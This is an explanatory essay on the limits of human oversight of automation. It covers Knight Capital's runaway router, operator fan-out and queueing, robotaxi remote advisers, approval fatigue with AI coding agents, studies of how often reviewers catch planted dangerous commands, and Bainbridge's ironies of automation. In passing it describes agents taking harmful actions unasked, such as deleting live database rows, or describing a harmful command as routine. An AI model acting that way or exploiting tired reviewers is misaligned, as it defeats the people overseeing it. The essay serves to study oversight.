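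Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

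In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and no second technician checked. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Orders with that flag ran correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth they started Power Peg, which kept sending out orders because the counter that would have stopped it was gone.

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
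|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 messages before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. |
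| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stopped, after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

According to the SEC, Knight received warning emails 89 minutes before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages. The SEC does not give times for each step of the response after the opening, but it found that people noticed the trouble almost at once and could not understand it. The account they were watching mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen lagged when volume was high and did not show the limits Knight had set for each account.

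The limit on that account was $2 million, and no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up buying about $3.5 billion of some shares and selling $3.15 billion of others, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit before anyone could read the figure on the screen. When the team did act, it relied on a wrong diagnosis and made the problem worse.

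The SEC found that Knight should have given its technical staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such a rule shortens the response because staff can stop the machine before they know what is wrong with it. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so a firm able to bear a loss of $50 million would have had five minutes to stop the system. If staff need one minute to notice the problem, ten to find the cause and one to disconnect, they are seven minutes late. If they are allowed to disconnect before looking for the cause, they stop the system in two minutes. An automatic trading halt can be faster still.

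### How many machines one person can attend to

Knight's staff were dealing with one emergency. An overseer with many machines can run out of time even when every problem is small and easy to solve. Robotics researchers describe this load using *interaction time*, which is how long a robot needs its operator's attention, and *neglect time*, which is how long it then works acceptably without it. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed *fan-out* as a measure of how many similar robots one person can run. In the form that later authors use,

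fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) is 18/2 + 1 = 10. The operator spends 2 minutes with each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 18 minutes run out. This leaves no spare time, so if one robot needs 3 minutes, all the others have to wait an extra minute, and the operator can't make up the lost minute.

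Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula, including the time a robot spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. If a robot waits 4 minutes per request, fan-out falls from 10 to 18/(2 + 4) + 1 = 4.

Queueing theory shows where this waiting comes from. Suppose requests for help arrive at random and take 2 minutes each on average, so that one operator can handle at most 30 an hour. The mean wait before the operator starts on a request is then

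mean wait = 2 minutes × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of the time that the operator is busy.

| Requests per hour | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |

Going from 15 to 27 requests an hour raises the work by 80% and makes the wait nine times as long. An operator can't use a quiet spell to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, and one who is nearly always busy has little time to clear a backlog. At 30 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit. The ten robots in the fan-out example would send exactly 30 an hour if none of them ever had to wait.

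The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. It also assumes a single operator who takes requests in order and never rests. If every request took exactly two minutes, the mean wait would be half as long. The formula overstates the wait for a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests.

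Operators can shorten waits by sharing a queue. Ten operators who take 270 requests an hour from one queue are each as busy as the single operator who takes 27. But the mean wait falls from 18 minutes to about 80 seconds, because a request waits only when all ten are occupied.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Driverless taxi companies use this kind of shared queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people are on duty worldwide as remote agents at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, and Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential. The cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. If a moving car averaged 17 miles an hour, there would be about 20 moving cars per agent.

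Other companies have disclosed less. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other developers of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can calculate how close the staff are to being overloaded. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress, which does not give the new figure.

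The companies were more open about what remote staff may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the other six companies described their arrangements in letters to the senator.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
| May Mobility | Approve a choice the vehicle proposes, or suggest one | No |
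| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it a short way forward or back | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | No, apart from a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which Waymo had used only in training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

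When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a human agent with the right training. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and its software usually resolves the question before the agent replies and can reject the agent's advice.

This arrangement scales better than continuous watching. Someone who watches one car without a break has a neglect time of zero and therefore a fan-out of one, and a company that doubles its fleet needs twice as many watchers. With advice on request, the work depends on the number of requests, which can fall as the software improves. Motional's letter gives an indication of how this happens. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles, and after the company improved the software's lane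 changes and avoidance, these made up about 6%. (The letter gives shares, so the total may have fallen by less.)

Remote advice can also tolerate more delay than remote driving. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a connection delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A delay of that length makes little difference when a car has stopped to wait for advice.

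A remote adviser cannot help with an emergency that lasts a second or two, so the car has to deal with it alone. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a student who walked out quickly from between two stopped cars near a school. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, and she was able to walk to the kerb. The remote agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the side of the road. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 17 miles an hour would travel over two metres before an instruction could reach it, even if the agent responded instantly.

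The main drawback of advice on request is that the car has to detect when it needs help. If its software misinterprets a scene with high confidence, it sends no request and nobody checks the scene. Someone watching continuously might catch the mistake, although the person at the wheel of a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not.

Even when the car requests help and has time to wait, the answer may be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other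 vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. The deadline condition did not cause this failure, because the car was stationary and could have waited. The case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would disregard unsafe advice.

Requests may also arrive all at once, which the queueing formula assumes they don't. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told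 Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

More staff would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the streets. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School. An agent who takes one request at a time from a shared pool sees one car's problem and may not know that another car has to move first.

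### When agents produce more than people can review

When a warehouse robot arm stops because it needs help, a person can restart it with a click. When a software agent finishes a task, somebody has to check its work, so the interaction time includes the review. If an agent works for 18 minutes and its output takes 30 minutes to check, fan-out is 18/30 + 1 = 1.6, so one person cannot keep two agents fully occupied. If a newer model does the same task in 6 minutes, fan-out falls to 1.2, because the agent spends more of its time waiting for the reviewer.

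Longer runs do not necessarily help, because an agent that runs for twice as long may produce twice as much to check, whereas a robot that works alone for twice as long usually needs no more attention afterwards. The ratio improves only if human checking grows more slowly than output, as it did for Bun, where automated tests did most of the checking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents work together, but does not quantify it.

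Once work arrives faster than people can check it, the wait for review keeps growing. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each piece can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If the agents deliver 24, the backlog grows by 8 a day. After 20 working days, 160 pieces are waiting, and the reviewer will not reach that day's output for another two weeks.

The backlog is worse if the agents keep working in the meantime. A robotaxi waiting for advice stands still and makes no further mistakes, but agents may build new work on work that no one has reviewed. An error found two weeks late may then have spread to everything built on it, and can be far harder to correct than on the first day. If the results are already in use, the criticism is late in the way Wiener described.

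A firm in this position can let some work through without human review, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did when its volume of changes tripled. It can also make the agents wait until a person has reviewed each piece, but this limits the firm to 16 pieces a day per reviewer, however fast the agents become.

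## How attention fails under repeated approvals

An agent that waits for permission gives its user unlimited time to judge each action, but that time only helps if the user reads the request. Someone who has allowed forty harmless commands may allow the forty-first at a glance. Developers call this tendency to stop reading prompts after many routine ones *approval fatigue*. Psychologists distinguish three failures of attention behind it, all much older than AI agents.

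Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's files. One user watches its log for an hour and misses the only line that matters because their *vigilance*, the readiness to notice and respond to a rare event, has fallen. A second user has never seen the agent make a mistake and answers email instead of watching, which is *complacency*. A third approves a request to delete "temporary files" even though they can see that the folder is named "invoices". This is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

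### Watching for a rare event

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring work, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

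*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a test Mackworth built that was easy and extremely dull. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, so only about 1% of its movements were skips that participants had to report. After half an hour, they missed more skips, and they did not recover while the session lasted. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely.

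Mackworth also tried telling people to be careful. In one version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to be on high alert and expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. In another version, a telephone call after an hour urged them to try harder, and performance rose sharply. The call also interrupted the task, so the interruption may have helped rather than the encouragement.

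Observers detect fewer signals as a session goes on, but the decline is moderate. In Mackworth's experiments, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories. After more than an hour, detection had fallen from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

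In this research, people catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. They also do worse when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Approving an agent's actions therefore gets harder when the agent becomes safer, because dangerous requests are rarer, and when it becomes faster, because harmless requests come more often.

However, in some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made recognition automatic, and the decline disappeared. Such practice probably works best when the signal always looks the same. It may help less with approving commands, because a dangerous command may differ from a harmless one only in a folder name.

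Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling a signal from its background or less willing to report one unless they are sure. *Signal detection theory*, a statistical account of such judgements, separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as catches. Both fall if people only become more reluctant to report, but if they lose the ability to tell the difference, catches fall and false alarms don't. *The vigilance decrement* notes that many experiments produce very few false alarms, which makes it hard to establish a real loss of ability. It also raises the simpler possibility that people stop looking for a while and report nothing during that time, which in the data resembles a mixture of the other two explanations.

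An approval prompt is harder to miss than a skipped step of Mackworth's pointer, but the user can answer the prompt without reading it, which has the same effect as looking away from the pointer.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Vigilance can fall even if the person has nothing else to do, but complacency requires a competing task. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. If a machine has been right a thousand times and other work is waiting, neglecting the machine is fairly sensible. The neglect does harm only when the machine fails. Users of AI agents almost always have competing tasks, since most people hand work to an agent so that they can do something else.

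Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong recommendation. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a decision aid that worked correctly many times and then failed for the first time, giving either wrong advice or none. They treat following the wrong advice as automation bias and being caught unprepared by the missing advice as complacency. Other researchers draw the line slightly differently, and Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention.

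Both failures can happen with approval prompts. An agent may describe a harmful command as routine, and the user believes it. Or the agent may take a harmful action without asking, and the user doesn't check because they expect a prompt for anything important.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. An employer who responds to a bad approval by telling staff to read more carefully is therefore using a method with a poor record. Teams were susceptible too, so adding a second approver will not necessarily fix the problem, particularly if each expects the other to read the request. Parasuraman and Manzey leave open that training could reduce the bias without eliminating it, and they look to system design for further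 help.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual judgement, while an unusual command needs slow, deliberate thought, and people do not easily switch between the two mid-task. A prompt usually arrives while the user is thinking about the project, and it looks like the previous thirty. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces describe the agent's actions in the agent's terms and give users little help in judging them.

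### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large test of how well people review such prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions with Anthropic's agent. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

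The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's *automated reviewer*, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
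|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the second column shows, the testers would have added little as a backup. Of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison pointed out that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the plainly harmful commands.

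Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of early dangerous commands but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall may reflect which testers were still answering. It isn't clear from the published account whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

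Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low average. Mackworth's participants started at a far higher level and declined much less. The vendor recorded only the click, so nobody can tell whether the testers failed to read the command, read it without recognizing the danger, or recognized the danger but assumed nothing bad could happen in a test.

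A serious limitation is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and had little to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete last month's work may be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care, and a developer with a deadline has more distractions than a paid tester. The study provides no way to measure these opposing effects.

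The design also removed one of a person's main advantages. Users know what they asked for and what their files are worth, so they can sometimes recognize that an ordinary-looking command is wrong for their project. The design did not test that knowledge because it inserted a clearly dangerous command into somebody else's code.

Anthropic had an interest in a low human score, because it was testing its own product and announced the results together with its decision to turn the automated reviewer on by default for many customers. The company also gives no *false-alarm rate* for the study, the share of harmless actions that were blocked. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on dangerous commands and be useless. The nearest figure in Anthropic's post comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but that figure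 doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

Even so, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the automated reviewer. An outside group could repeat the test fairly easily, preferably with participants' own code and a count of false alarms.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These results are consistent with the experiment but do not strongly confirm it. Users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged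 sessions.

The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the advice. This recommendation is odd given a 13.6% catch rate. It makes more sense if, instead of answering fifty prompts in a row, the person receives one important request a day and knows that it is important, but the study did not test that situation.

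### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and says a rate this high suggests many are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because most commands are harmless and a careful person should approve those.

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The table compares three reviewers.

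| Reviewer | Commands approved | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 990 | 10 of 10 |
| Rejects 30 commands at random | 970 | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

The perfect reviewer approves 99%, which is more than the 97% of the person who rejects commands at random. A manager who saw only the approval rates might congratulate the wrong one. The useful measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer stops, along with the false-alarm rate. (The opposite of the catch rate is the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions let through.)

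Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which commands were dangerous, and in ordinary use nobody has a complete list. In its study, Anthropic solved this by planting the dangerous command. A firm could use the same method to test how well its own staff review prompts, as long as approving the planted command is harmless.

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. An increase from 93% to 97% means the share of rejected prompts fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive in those months, but the agent may also have made fewer objectionable requests, or the company may have counted different prompts.

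Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. This is good evidence that the same group of users can be demanding about what they approve. Plans appear less often, before the work starts, and describe the work in terms the user cares about. A command such as a file deletion appears in the middle of the work, and its consequences may depend on details that are not on the screen.

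But the two rejection rates do not measure the same thing. Many people who reject a plan are probably changing the goal rather than stopping something dangerous. The 39% is also not a catch rate, for the same reason that the 97% is not a miss rate. And a good plan does not guarantee safe commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. If the agent departs from the plan, a user who relied on it may see no reason to check.

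### Users who switch the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. (A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, including deleting files and installing software.) Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely. Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

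The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some time clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

In those sessions there is no prompt, so the catch rate at the prompt is zero. The user has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop: they can still watch the agent and stop it, but they may not be watching. Users also make this change privately, so an employer who believes that a person approves every command may be wrong about a large part of the staff.

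Switching prompts off can be reasonable. Someone who experiments with a copy of a project on a spare computer loses little if the agent deletes it. Some users may also give up less protection than they seem to, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. The risk is greatest for people who turn prompts off for a harmless project and leave them off when they move to one that matters.

### How many prompts to send

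If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model of a tired reviewer. The model assigns the reviewer a reliability, the probability of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, prompts − capacity))

Here *prompts* is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far, and *capacity* is the number they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. Each prompt after that lowers reliability, the share of dangerous actions caught, by 0.02 until it reaches 0.2 at prompt 65 and stays there. At prompt 50, for example, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

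Turan, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, and proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step. The idea of modelling an expert who tires comes from earlier research.

Turan applied the curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, selected to include many difficult cases. A program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous ones run unseen, but the reviewer tires sooner. Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, whether unreviewed or approved by the reviewer.

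| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending 64% of actions to the reviewer means 80 prompts instead of 125. The reviewer's average reliability is about 0.64 over those 80 prompts, compared with 0.48 over all 125. This gain outweighs the harm from dangerous actions that the program wrongly allows by itself.

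Suppose a dangerous command arrives as prompt 50, after 49 harmless ones. The reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the program had allowed 25 of the harmless commands without asking, the dangerous one would have been prompt 25, and the reviewer would certainly have stopped it.

Showing reviewers fewer prompts helps only if the program can tell harmless actions from dangerous ones better than chance. If it withheld prompts at random, every dangerous action without a prompt would run unchecked, whereas even the most exhausted reviewer in the model stops one in five. The best policy would then be to send every action for review.

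Sorting is difficult partly because people may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan labelled the 125 actions, then had an AI model label them again in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, but an action such as installing an unfamiliar software package is harder to classify.

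The simulation's general pattern deserves more confidence than its exact rates. The high rates of missed danger are partly due to the difficult actions, but the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything makes the results too favourable. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. If the reviewer in Turan's model started at 17% and tired in the same proportion, the best threshold would be the same. Sending only the actions above that threshold, rather than all of them, would raise the share of dangerous actions caught from 7% to only about 10%.

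## How overseers lose understanding and skill

A half-hour break restored the attention of Mackworth's participants, but rest doesn't help a person who has forgotten how a process works or never learned. Such a person can read every alarm and approval prompt carefully and still not know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of how automation produces such overseers. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, with some examples from aircraft.

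### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator keeps whatever is left, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Usually the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires understanding and skill that operators used to gain by running the plant themselves.

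Overseers can lose their physical skill with the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, and the output settles smoothly. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years and then watched it run itself may control it like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

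Operators also need to know how the process behaves, or they cannot work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of the process develops only through use and feedback, and that people will understand and remember little of it from classroom teaching.

An operator who controls a plant manually has a mental picture of what it is doing now and what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system has no such picture and must act on very little information.

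Operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when their skills have declined. Suppose five operators share a plant that needs 2,000 manual adjustments a year, four of them in emergencies, so each operator makes an average of 400. If a new control system handles everything except the emergencies, each operator acts less than once a year on average. If engineers then improve the system to handle three of the four emergencies, each operator acts an average of once every five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

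In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and weighs more information, so a person cannot check those decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company automated them because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

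Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, the controller lets in more liquid and the level stays normal. The operator sees the level fall only when the inlet valve is fully open and the leak is already large.

### Logic and evidence in the argument

It takes no experiment to show that when a machine takes over the routine cases, people practise them less and are left with the cases that the designers could not specify. But those cases may be easy for a person. The software could not handle the empty blue tote on the crew chief's screen, though anyone can recognize an empty tote. Bainbridge's argument applies fully only when the remaining cases are hard for people too.

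Her claim about checking is also too broad. A person can sometimes verify a decision they could not have made, as a mathematician does with a proof that someone else found. Her claim holds best where checking would mean repeating the whole calculation at the machine's speed.

Only evidence can show how fast skills fade, which ones fade first and whether training can replace practice. Bainbridge had evidence that experienced and inexperienced operators control a process differently. She also reported "some concern" that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual, which she took as a sign of how much skill matters to people.

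Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) later tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. At least for pilots, Bainbridge seems to have been more right about the loss of knowledge than about the loss of manual skill, and people who oversee software rely almost entirely on knowledge.

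### Taking over after watching

Psychologists call the difficulty of resuming a task after watching a machine do it the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. "Out of the loop" here means that the person has lost track of the task, though they may still be able to stop the machine.

An experiment published in 1995 used a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision. It compared five arrangements: no help, a system that recommended a choice, one that acted if the person agreed, one that acted unless the person objected, and one that made every choice itself. Participants with more automation tended to have poorer situation awareness, mainly because they noticed the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for their task. A person who watches a program choose a route can take in the facts without comparing the options, as they would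 if they had to choose. When the expert system failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a test of 30 people on a more complex control task. The researchers divided the work into monitoring, producing options, choosing one and carrying it out, and varied whether a person or the machine did each. Automating the last step helped most while everything worked, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

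Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied simulated telerobots handling nuclear material, a job similar to the undersea work for which Sheridan and Verplank devised their levels of automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved somewhat and workload fell, but the operators knew less about what was happening and did worse after a failure.

The table gives the results of all three as rank correlations. A value of +1 means more automation always went with a better result, −1 means it always went with a worse one, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

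| Experiment | Routine work | Work after the automation failed | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (1995) | No figure | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Control task (1999) | +0.64 | About 0 | +0.60 |
| Telerobots (2000) | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 |

The middle row shows that treating automation as a single quantity can be misleading. Ranking the arrangements from least to most automated shows no relation with recovery, but taking people out of carrying out the task made recovery worse.

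### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, including these three. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the hypothesis behind the meta-analysis (DOA stands for degree of automation). They named the predicted pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They expected more automation to improve results and lighten the operator's workload while the machine worked, but to make results worse when it failed.

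| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages point in the predicted direction, though the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. But situation awareness fell as automation increased in only five of the eleven experiments that measured it, showed no relation to automation in four, and rose in two.

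The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared automation that gathers and analyses information with automation that selects an action. Across six such experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. The result fits the idea that people stay prepared by making choices themselves, which would matter for AI agents because they choose nearly all their own actions.

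More automation can still be worthwhile despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose automation saves $100 on each successful run, and each failure costs $50,000 more than it would have with a well-practised operator. The automation saves money overall if fewer than about one run in 500 fails. A company can therefore profit from a system that leaves its operators badly prepared, especially if somebody else bears the cost of the failures.

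### The dispute over control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computer system, which had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and they dealt with faults such as a valve that failed to close. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at these tasks, and they scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

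The most damaging objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the failure was in a plant valve, while the system that helped the crews kept working throughout. A good system that is still working should help with a faulty valve, so this failure could not test whether relying on the system had weakened the crews' own skills.

They also object to the measure of awareness. Operators were asked how important various readings were at a given moment, which they might know from general training without knowing whether a valve was open or shut. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted this because performance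 had not suffered.

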